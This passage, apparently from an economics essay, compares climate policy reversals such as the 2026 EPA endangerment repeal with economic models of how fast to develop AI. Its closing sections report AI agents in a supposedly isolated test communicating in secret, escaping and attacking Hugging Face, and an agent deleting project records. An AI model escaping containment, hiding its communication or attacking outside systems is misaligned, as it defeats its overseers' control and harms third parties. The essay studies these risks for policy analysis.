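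Pindyck has made some of the same complaints about the damage equations, but a weak estimate does not justify using zero, which is what an agency does when it leaves climate damage out of its calculations. Someone who thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that the damage was $190 a tonne, and a nine-in-ten chance that there was none, should still use $19. E&E News' *Inside EPA's analysis for killing the endangerment finding* points out that even the first Trump administration used a reduced figure.

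Clark also wrote that he knew of no Supreme Court decision that required agencies to put a money value on emissions. He told agencies that if a lower appeals court did require it, they should ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", which means declining to treat an appeals court's ruling as binding in other cases. The ruling that had forced agencies to value carbon therefore no longer guarantees that they will.

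### The repeal of the endangerment finding

In 2026 the second Trump administration went further and attacked the legal basis for regulating emissions. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. That law requires the EPA to regulate a pollutant from new vehicles once it finds that the pollutant endangers public health or welfare. The EPA made this endangerment finding in 2009 and later set emission standards for cars and trucks. On 12 February 2026 it repealed both the finding and the standards.

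EPA's *Final Rule* (2026), a fact sheet, gives two reasons for the repeal. It says that the agency has no legal authority to regulate vehicle emissions for the sake of the global climate, and that the standards are futile because they have no material effect on global warming.

The stock problem applies to the second reason. The EPA expects the repeal to add 8.3 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2055. If all of that were carbon dioxide, it would warm the planet by about 0.004°C at the IPCC's central estimate. That is tiny, but almost any single source looks tiny on this measure. In 2005 American vehicles produced about 4 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, more than any country except China, the United States, Russia and India.

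The EPA's cost-benefit analysis of the repeal put no value on climate damage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), the analysis's four scenarios ranged from a net cost of $180 billion to a net benefit of $920 billion. The $1.3 trillion in savings that the EPA advertises includes cheaper vehicles but leaves out the extra fuel and repairs. Two of the scenarios ignore fuel costs after two and a half years, and a third assumes cheap oil. The net cost almost certainly comes from the fourth, which does neither.

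Multiplying the extra emissions by each administration's figure gives a rough idea of how much the choice matters.

| Value per tonne | Extra climate damage | Net benefit of the repeal, lowest to highest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | −$180 billion to $920 billion |
| $8 | $66 billion | −$250 billion to $850 billion |
| $51 | $420 billion | −$600 billion to $500 billion |
| $190 | $1.6 trillion | −$1.8 trillion to −$0.7 trillion |

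At $190 a tonne, the repeal does more harm than good in every scenario. At $51 the result depends on fuel costs, and at $8 climate damage hardly affects it. The table is not adjusted for inflation since 2020, and it is based on the assumption that the rising damage from later emissions roughly offsets discounting. It also leaves out the health effects of soot and smog, which the EPA valued in 2024 but not in 2026. The two analyses have almost the same estimate of the effect on emissions. In 2024 the EPA expected its latest standards to avoid 8.2 billion tonnes, nearly the amount it now expects their repeal to add.

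Opponents of the repeal began suing the day it was published. They include health groups, 24 states and the Zero Emission Transportation Association, a trade group whose members have invested in electric vehicles. The EPA had supported its proposal with a report by five scientists chosen by the Department of Energy. The challengers had some reason for confidence because a federal court later ruled that the department had broken transparency law in running that group. The EPA then stopped directly disputing climate science. But in *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), Kranz, Jenks and Dewey argue that the final rule still depends on the scientific conclusion that vehicle emissions are too small to matter.

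The case has moved slowly. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the appeals court in Washington set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for the main arguments. Menton, who supports the repeal, suspects the challengers of stalling until a new president can reverse it in 2029. When the challengers sought a pause in July, their stated reason was that the EPA had replaced its analysis of futility after public comment had closed. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that on 5 October the court refused a request by a group of young plaintiffs to suspend the repeal during the case. The repeal remains in force.

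The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program warns that if the courts accept that the Clean Air Act gives the EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, later administrations could not use the Act to regulate them. A future president could then restore the $190 figure in a day but would have far fewer rules to apply it to.

### What is harder to reverse

Frequent reversals can discourage investment even while a policy is in force. Suppose a battery factory costs $100 million to build. It will be worth $150 million if emission standards survive the next election and $60 million if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Building now yields an average profit of $5 million. If the company instead waits for the result, at a cost of $5 million, and builds only if the standards survive, its average profit is $20 million. It should therefore wait, for the same reason that Arrow and Fisher's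 planner should leave the land undeveloped.

American wind power shows a similar pattern. A federal tax credit was due to expire at the end of 2012, and Congress renewed it only in the first days of 2013. Developers installed about 13 gigawatts in 2012 and about 1 gigawatt in 2013. The drop overstates the investment lost, because companies had rushed to finish some projects before the deadline.

Evidence on the 2026 repeal is weaker because commentators have so far offered only predictions. In *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis*, Tsai (2026) expects the repeal to expose businesses to more lawsuits and to differing state rules. If he is right, companies will face new uncertainty despite lighter federal regulation.

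Laws have lasted somewhat longer than estimates. Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, and Trump could not cancel the law by executive order as he had cancelled the interagency estimates. But a law supported by one party may last only until the other controls Congress and the presidency. In 2025 a new Congress repealed parts of the act, including a fund for reducing greenhouse gases and a grant programme for cutting pollution.

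Divided authority can provide more protection against reversal. California sets its own vehicle standards under EPA waivers. The second Trump administration tried to make those waivers open to repeal by Congress, but a court blocked the attempt. At the end of October 2026, the administration was still asking the appeals court in Washington to overturn that decision (Goldberg 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*).

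Policies also last longer if ending them would cost people money. The European Union has limited emissions from power stations and factories with tradable permits since 2005. If the scheme ended, companies' permits would lose their value and governments would lose the revenue from selling new ones. Germany's twenty-year price guarantee for solar power had similar protection, since a later government could close it to newcomers more easily than it could cut payments to people who had already bought panels. A later government also could not undo the fall in solar prices that the guarantee had helped cause.

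The same protections can preserve a bad policy. American farmers and distillers have invested heavily in turning maize into ethanol, and the rules that require its use have survived several changes of government despite research that found no reduction in emissions. Making a policy hard to repeal also makes it hard to correct, so the case for doing so is strongest where the evidence behind the policy is least likely to change.

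## Economic models of how fast to develop AI

Governments that want lasting rules for a new technology have reason to learn about it first. Since 2023, economists have built formal models of how quickly to develop or adopt AI. The models differ mainly in what they assume happens during a delay. People may learn whether AI is dangerous just by waiting, or only by using it. Researchers may make it safer in the meantime. Delay also postpones any benefits.

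### When time reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that students were learning less. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

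In the model, a disaster that is coming strikes at a constant rate, so every quiet year makes it less likely that one is coming at all. In the numerical illustration, society starts with a 20 percent belief in a disaster, which would strike at a rate of 5 percent a year. After ten quiet years the belief has fallen to 13 percent, and after thirty to 5 percent. A sector should adopt the new technology once

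extra output this year > *p* × *λ* × *s* × loss from being stuck

where *p* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it would strike, and *s* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. Sectors where misuse would do little harm adopt early and the most dangerous ones adopt last. The reasoning resembles Arrow and Fisher's case for leaving land undeveloped, since adoption can wait but may be impossible to undo.

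Faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a new technology more slowly. The table applies the formula to the illustration's values, with a 4 percent discount rate, an old technology that improves by 2 percent a year, and a 50 percent chance of getting stuck. Damage ranges across sectors from one to five times the new technology's output.

| Yearly improvement of the new technology | Sectors using it after 20 years | After 30 years | After 40 years | After 50 years |
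|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 3% | 29% | 78% | 100% |
| 3.0% | 11% | 40% | 92% | 100% |
| 3.6% | 9% | 26% | 55% | 100% |
| 3.9% | 3% | 8% | 16% | 30% |

Raising the new technology's growth rate from 2.6 to 3 percent speeds up adoption, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner. Above 3 percent, faster growth favors slower adoption. Potential damage grows with the technology, and when the growth rate is close to the discount rate, benefits in the distant future count nearly as much as benefits today. Permanent damage then matters much more than losing a few years of benefits.

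The model has no solution if growth reaches the discount rate, because the value of the future becomes infinite. It therefore cannot be applied to the 20 or 30 percent growth that some economists forecast for a fully automated economy. It also assumes that society learns about the technology just as fast when no sector uses it as when many do. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread.

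In the model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems. If governments can't set such taxes, they can still do some good by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

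### When only use reveals the danger

The case for holding back is weaker if people learn about harm only by using the technology. In an invented example, a technology is worth 10 a year if safe and causes 60 a year in damage if unsafe, and the chance that it is unsafe is 20 percent. Using it everywhere loses 4 a year on average, so a society that could never learn more should reject it. But a trial in 5 percent of the economy would reveal whether it is safe. If the technology is unsafe and the trial cannot be reversed, society loses 3 a year, or 0.6 on average. If it is safe, society can use it everywhere and gain 10 a year, or 8 on average. A society that waits without a trial learns nothing and misses that gain.

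*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) places Joshua Gans's 2025 article on AI adoption in this group of models. Economists call the mechanism learning by doing, a term also used for solar panels getting cheaper with practice. Here it means learning about harm by trying the technology. A trial is much less useful if the harm appears only at full scale, or if a single failure anywhere could cause all the harm.

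Koh and Sanguanmoo combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back. Both scaling and the passage of time may reveal whether the technology is good or bad. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too willing to take risks, because it gets extra gains if things go well or escapes some of the harm if they go badly. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how reckless it is.

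They recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how quickly it would scale the technology itself, using only what it knows, and forbids the firm to go faster. The firm may go slower, and the regulator adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. This policy gives society the best result in the worst case the regulator can imagine.

An invented example shows why. Society gains 10 from the next advance if the technology is good and loses 10 if it is bad, while the firm gains 10 or loses only 4. Society wants to stop when the chance of a bad technology passes 50 percent, but the firm continues until it passes 71 percent. If the firm stops before the limit, that chance must be above 71 percent, so society would want to stop too. The firm's private knowledge can therefore make society better off than if the regulator had steered the technology itself, but not worse off. No policy can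 guarantee more than that, because the firm might know nothing the regulator doesn't.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, of the policies with the best guarantee, this is the only one that a regulator would never want to replace later. It therefore avoids a weakness of the 1990s plans for late emission cuts, which later governments had good reason to abandon. But the theorem assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same, so the policy could still be replaced if an election brings in a regulator with different aims.

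The theorem does not determine how strict the limit should be. In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo thought a 2023 public letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not yet caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. Someone who in 2023 expected more harm could have accepted their theorem and still set the limit at zero.

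### When delay buys protection

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies delay that gives researchers time to make AI safer. The catastrophe in his model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. He measures the danger as a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives an 11 percent chance of catastrophe in that year.

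Gan divides the hazard into two parts, following Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the danger of operating an AI system, and it accumulates every month the system runs. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a more capable system, and it does not depend on how long the advance takes. Suppose a system has a state hazard of 0.5 percent a month and the step to its successor adds 3 percent. A company that takes six months over the step accumulates a hazard of 6 percent, 3 percent of each kind. If it takes twelve months, the total rises to 9 percent, so slowing down can help only if someone uses the extra time to reduce the danger.

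In the model, the hazard in any month is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of 0.69 to *S* halves the danger of every later system. The same computer chips can do safety research, build stronger systems or serve customers, so a company has to divide its computing power among the three.

#### Two promises

Gan examines two promises that a regulator might make. The first is a risk ceiling, which limits the hazard in any month. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has suggested a cap of 1 percent per company. The second is a development deadline, which limits how late any advance may arrive, so that a rival country does not overtake the leader. Gan sets the deadline at twelve months because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

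His scenario runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, so catastrophe would typically arrive within days or weeks. The ceiling for three companies together is 0.0492 a month, so safety research has to cut the hazard by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings.

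At the productivity Gan fits to the scenario, one halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety research, so meeting the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline is 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. If safety research were half as productive, meeting the ceiling would take at least 34 months, and no rule could also meet the deadline. The lowest productivity at which a rule might meet both is 0.57 of the fitted value.

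That minimum leaves no computing power for building the more capable systems, so a real plan needs some room to spare. In Gan's plan, the company spends twelve months on safety research alone and then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so by the time development starts, work that would have taken half of its chips takes only an eighth. The company can keep using most of the rest for safety research.

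| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of customer services over five years | Loss over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | breaks the ceiling | 75% | none | none |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare chips into safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% | 100% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share spare chips with customers | 1 | 8% | 4.1% | about half |

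The 75 percent risk applies at the fitted productivity, while the other risks apply at the lowest productivity each plan can tolerate. At the fitted productivity, the twelve-month plan leaves a 2 percent risk.

Customers would get nothing for the first two and a half years, but the loss over five years would be only 13 percent because computing power keeps doubling. It grows about a thousandfold over the five years, so most of the value arrives near the end. This reasoning resembles the old argument that future people will be richer, and it fails if growth in computing power slows.

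A monthly ceiling by itself also does little to limit total risk. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the cumulative chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. The plans in the table have a much lower cumulative risk only because they keep the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time.

#### Judgments behind the numbers

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the year's lead are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from another of the project's judgments, that close supervision of companies would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. He assumes that this supervision amounts to a twelve-month pause. Other forecasters put the danger much lower. Gan cites a group that gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent.

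His productivity thresholds stay the same when he starts from a lower risk, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. Whatever numbers he chooses, a regulator can't promise both a strict ceiling and a short delay without knowing that safety research works well enough.

#### When to pause

If safety research achieves nothing, most slowdowns in Gan's model do harm. Cutting the share of computing power that builds new systems from 50 to 7.7 percent raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring companies to use older AI models for their research raises the chance by 16.8 points, because this slows progress most near the end, when each month is most dangerous.

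An early twelve-month pause is an exception and lowers the risk by 4.7 points. Computing power accumulates during the pause, so the company later passes through the dangerous stages faster. This result assumes that each step is equally dangerous however fast the company takes it. If rushed steps are more dangerous, the pause could increase the risk.

When safety research does work, a short pause is worthwhile if

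*m* × *A* > *w*

where *m* is the share of later hazard that a month of research removes, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of running the current system for another month. Gan credits versions of this condition to Damon Binder and to a 2026 working paper by Bostrom. At the start of the scenario, the left side is 0.119 and the right side 0.002. By month 16, the current system has become so dangerous, and so little of the path remains, that pausing adds more risk than it removes.

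Bostrom's paper raises the possibility that a later pause is more valuable because researchers learn more from stronger systems. Gan tests this with a twelve-month pause. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, starting at once is best and lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early findings go out of date, the best time to start is month 9. Waiting until then leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent from starting at once. This gain is small, and it depends on a regulator recognising the right month.

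### What people give up by waiting

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked in 2024 how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10 percent a year. The answer depends mainly on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer, which *η* measures in the Ramsey rule.

Let *C* be consumption, measured in multiples of the level at which life would be worth nothing. If *η* is 2, a year of life is worth 1 − 1/*C*, which can never exceed 1. Someone who consumes 100 already has 0.99, so unlimited wealth would add only about 1 percent and justify at most a 1 percent risk of death. If *η* is 1, a year of life is worth the logarithm of *C*, which has no upper limit. Raising consumption from 100 to 10,000 doubles that value and would justify a risk of death of up to 50 percent.

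*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates the largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction under many combinations of assumptions. In the cases below, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent. The last column shows the results for a different starting level of consumption.

| *η* | Largest acceptable risk, published result | If today's consumption is 100 |
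|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Growiec and Prettner consider values of *η* above 1 the most realistic. They conclude that a planner who acts for humanity might refuse to develop an AI that could replace all human labour unless the extinction risk could be almost eliminated. But their published figures fit a starting consumption of about 47,000, which means that life would still be worth living on less than a ten-thousandth of what people consume today and that further wealth would add almost nothing. With a starting value of 100, the acceptable risk at an *η* of 1.5 is about twenty times larger. With either starting value, the acceptable risk still differs sharply between an *η* of 1 and an *η* of 1.5.

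In climate economics, a lower discount rate favours early emissions cuts, but here its effect depends on *η*. With *η* at 1, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 0.2 percent raises the acceptable risk from 34 to 88 percent, because the planner gives more weight to centuries of rapid growth. With *η* at 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 percent.

#### Longer lives and a dangerous period

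Even people who care little about extra wealth may accept a large risk if AI also prevents deaths, because an extra year of life does not lose its value as quickly as an extra car. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calls this a surprising finding of his 2024 article. If AI doubled someone's remaining life from 40 to 80 good years, that person could take up to a 50 percent risk of immediate death and be no worse off on average. Bostrom's 2026 paper also considers timing for people who are already alive. The case for speed is strongest for them, because some will die during any delay. Someone who also counts future generations would accept much less risk, because those generations would lose everything in an extinction and little from a delay.

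Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner give a different reason for speed in their work on existential risk and growth. According to Jones, they suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face serious danger but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth could get people through it sooner.

Suppose a society faces a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe each year until its income doubles, when it can afford to remove the danger. At 2 percent growth this takes 35 years, and the risk adds up to about 7 percent. At 4 percent growth it takes about 18 years, and the risk is halved. Now suppose the technology that produces the growth also carries a one-time 5 percent risk of catastrophe. If faster growth leaves this one-time risk unchanged, it still lowers the total risk from 12 to 8.5 percent. If faster growth doubles the one-time risk to 10 percent, the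 total rises to 13.5 percent, and slower growth is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument therefore applies more clearly to dangers that already exist than to dangers that AI progress creates.

#### Paying for safety without slowing down

Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of average consumption, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

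In Jones's main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year. He also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. In 65 percent of them, the best policy was to spend at least 1 percent of GDP, and in 33 percent it was to spend nothing. He concludes that spending at least 1 percent is justified in most cases, even without counting future generations.

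The main result, spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, looks too high. By Jones's own figures, that spending costs 158 percent of one year's GDP, while eliminating the half of the risk that can be removed is worth only about 60 percent. The model appears to measure spending against ten years of output but value lives in single years of consumption. With the units matched, a 1 percent risk justifies no spending in the main case. Spending 1 percent of GDP becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.6 percent, and at a 5 percent risk the best policy is to spend about 8 percent of GDP. Jones's recommendation can still be right, but only if the risk is higher than his main case assumes. The 5 percent figure is at the low end of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that he cites.

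### Borrowed methods and missing measurements

The models recommend different speeds largely because they answer different questions.

| Model | Effect of waiting | Recommendation | Input nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Reveals whether a disaster is coming | Adopt gradually, with the most dangerous sectors last | How likely a disaster is and how often sectors get stuck |
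| Gans | Teaches little without use | Use the technology enough to learn about harm | How much harm small-scale use reveals |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Teaches, as does use | A speed limit that changes with the evidence | How strict the limit should be |
| Gan | Gives time for safety research | Research first, then develop, if research is productive enough | How much danger a month of research removes |
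| Growiec and Prettner | Postpones growth and avoids extinction risk | Accept only a tiny risk if *η* is above 1 | Humanity's attitude to the risk of extinction |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Prolongs a dangerous period | Faster growth may be safer | Whether haste makes each advance more dangerous |
| Bostrom | Adds exposure but may allow better research later | Choose the moment of a pause carefully | How much more researchers learn from stronger systems |
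| Jones, 2025 | Not considered | Spend at least 1% of GDP on safety in most cases | How much risk the money removes |

Several of these models use methods from environmental economics. Gan starts from models of environmental catastrophe in which the danger depends on a stock that people control, such as accumulated pollution. He adds a second stock, safety knowledge, which reduces the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman build on work by Weitzman and by Martin and Pindyck, and they count the model of directed technical change among the earlier studies of harmful technologies. Jones's value of life, 180 years of consumption, has the same role as Weitzman's *λ*, which started at 100.

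Gan also borrows Weitzman's 1974 comparison of prices and quantities. A carbon tax fixes the price of emissions and leaves their amount uncertain, while a limited number of permits does the reverse. Similarly, a risk ceiling fixes the danger and leaves the delay uncertain. Meeting Gan's ceiling by slowing development delays AI by 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. A rule that fixes the shares of computing power makes the delay predictable but leaves the danger uncertain. A government that most fears a foreign rival would prefer fixed shares, and one that most fears losing control of AI would prefer the risk ceiling.

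There are no data to put into the borrowed equations. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe or how the danger divides between state hazard and step hazard, and nobody has shown whether today's safety methods will work on much stronger systems. Gan assumes an even split between the two hazards. Better measurement would be valuable even if it only set a lower bound on the productivity of safety research. If a regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, instead of only those below 0.69 times that value, the plan of Gan's that keeps both promises while giving up the least would give up 4.1 percent of five-year services instead of 13 percent.

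## Where the climate case fits AI and where it does not

Writers outside economics mostly draw on the history of climate policy rather than its equations, and they take opposite lessons from it. The Resources essay calls for new laws because companies have no incentive to slow down without them, though its author admits not knowing how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written in 2026 by someone who has spent most of their career on climate, warns that AI may leave less time to learn from mistakes. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist for The American Conservative is sceptical of the new warnings because he or she remembers climate deadlines that passed without disaster, though less so than before.

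When governments wait to act, people go on emitting greenhouse gases and companies go on building AI. A pause in AI development is therefore early action, even though the word "waiting" could also describe it.

### What accumulates

Carbon dioxide does its damage through its accumulated total, and most of the warming would last for centuries even if the world stopped emitting it. Gan divides the danger from AI into step hazard and state hazard. Unlike warming, the state hazard of running a dangerous system ends the day a company switches it off, provided no copies exist elsewhere.

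Running an AI system can be dangerous before anyone sells it. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could hack in an environment supposedly cut off from the internet. According to Cho, in *AI's dangerous rush is already raising alarms*, the agents communicated in secret, found a way out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of answers to their assigned tasks. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) cautions that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test. But it also reports that Switzerland's cyber security centre has confirmed real intrusions in which attackers used AI agents, some of them against operators of critical infrastructure. Many of the weaknesses were familiar, but agents have made them easy to exploit, and this kind of harm grows as agents are used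 more.

Parts of the AI problem do resemble a stock. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall the copies. Dependence on AI can also build up. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, told Chico Harlan for *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) that disaster could come gradually, as people automate one process after another until a fully automated system goes wrong.

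But nobody can calculate an equivalent budget for AI. Climate scientists can convert a temperature limit into tonnes of emissions because each tonne causes about the same warming. No comparable figure links computing power or test scores to the chance of catastrophe. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from 2023, notes that there may be a threshold at which AI escapes human control, but that nobody knows where it is. Someone who says the world has three years to act on AI may be right, but can't calculate that deadline the way Stocker calculated his.

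### Whether knowledge comes before harm

Scientists took four decades to narrow the range for climate sensitivity. Evidence about AI arrives within months, but the systems change about as quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months.

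METR then spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

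METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The review was published on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date, which is about as long as one doubling. By then Anthropic had finished training two newer models.

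The public knew even less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. He adds that METR's team had not expected much acceleration.

The July attack was more hopeful evidence, because people learned about a danger before it caused a catastrophe. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the intruding agents in four and a half days, nearly three a minute, and one of its own AI systems raised the alarm. However, The Indian Express' *AI's real danger is not the future* says people did not notice the agents' behaviour for weeks. Learning from accidents works only if small accidents come before large ones, and nobody knows whether they would before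 a loss of control over AI.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the best-known argument for waiting to act on AI risk. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he expected AI to improve gradually, with many competing suppliers, so that people could deal with most problems as they appeared. He argued that controlling past technologies had usually required detailed knowledge of how they worked, and that nobody yet had such knowledge of advanced AI. He saw no more reason to fear losing control of a firm to an AI than to a group of humans, and he thought liability insurance could cover much of the harm to bystanders.

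Some of this has held up. METR found faster progress rather than the sudden leap by a single system that Hanson doubted, and researchers in 2026 can study real agents that they could only imagine in 2022. But gradual progress helps only if people can keep up with it. According to Daily Maverick, the AI Futures Project forecast on 10 November 2026 that AI would outperform the leading human AI researchers during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. This is a small group's judgment and may be wrong, but if it is right, a law that takes two years to write will come too late.

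Hanson also argued that money invested now would pay for far more analysis later. This was a good argument in the 1990s climate dispute because $31 invested at 5 percent grows to $100 in 24 years. The argument is weaker over two years, when $100 grows to only about $110.

### Whether late action still works

AI companies can change course much faster than the owners of power stations. OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns in the autumn of 2026, and nobody had to scrap a data centre. In this respect the case for waiting is stronger for AI than for the climate.

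Late action works better against some harms than others. The Indian Express describes an AI agent that mistakenly deleted about 15 percent of the records of a Bengaluru project that photographs and scans old inscriptions. The photographs may be gone for good, but the project is improving its backups and others can do the same. Similarly, after a government sees the damage, it can tighten rules on fraud or compensate people who lose their jobs.

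None of this helps against a system that people can no longer switch off. The European Union's AI Act requires a way to deactivate certain systems safely, but Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) consider the practical value of such measures debatable in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. In the invented climate policy example used earlier, waiting made sense only if late action could prevent at least 47.5 percent of the harm. Late action may well prevent that much of the harm from AI fraud, but it would prevent almost none of the harm from a system beyond control.

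Governments also have to use the chance when it comes. *Notes from the other existential risk* lists floods, heatwaves and a hurricane that produced no proportionate change in climate policy. It predicted that the Hugging Face attack would fade in the same way, because people soon met the initial shock by pointing out that OpenAI had switched off the guardrails on purpose. The response was larger than predicted, but it consisted mostly of voluntary steps by companies.

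### Whether safety gets cheaper

In many places clean energy is now cheaper than fossil fuels. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* suggests that safe AI is unlikely ever to gain the same price advantage over unsafe AI, and that nuclear safety is a closer comparison. That seems right about the most severe risks, because no single customer will pay much to lower the risk of human extinction. It seems too pessimistic about ordinary risks, since customers will pay for an agent that doesn't delete their files.

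Better AI could make safety researchers more productive. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. This is weak evidence, and the company's models had improved only about twice as fast as before. Still, safety researchers can presumably use the same tools. If AI doubled the speed of both safety and capability research, work that took two years would take one. Safety research would keep pace with capability research, but courts, legislatures and outside inspectors would have one year to prepare instead of two.

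Whether safety keeps pace with capability also depends on how companies divide their researchers and computing power between the two. If research follows profit, as it does in models of directed technical change, most of it will go to capability. As in Goulder and Mathai's argument for postponing emission cuts, waiting helps only if somebody does the research in the meantime.

### What early action gives up

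A country that replaces a coal plant with solar panels still gets electricity, but one that delays AI may lose benefits it cannot get another way. One such benefit might be a cure for cancer, which, as *Notes from the other existential risk* observes, nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would provide.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a figure invented for illustration, delaying it by a year would lead to 6 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 0.07 percentage points. If that chance is 10 percent, reducing it by a hundredth would be more than enough. If it is 0.05 percent, the delay would lose more lives than it saved even if it removed the whole risk.

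The example concerns a halt, the kind of policy that John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued against in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He wanted governments to support research into safe AI instead of restricting the field, partly because countries that ignored a ban would take the lead. His argument is much weaker against audits or a duty to report accidents, which need not delay a medicine. Cochrane's complaint about nuclear power is harder to dismiss, because rules that look modest at first can grow until they stop an industry.

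Reducing the risk from AI should cost less than reducing the risk from climate change. Cutting emissions means rebuilding much of the world's energy system for trillions of dollars, and the 2023 essay predicted that the cost of AI safety measures would be trivial in comparison. Jones estimates that substantial safety spending is worthwhile, but unlike replacing coal plants, this spending is optional, because a government can start with the cheapest measures and learn what they achieve.

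### Who has to agree, and who can check

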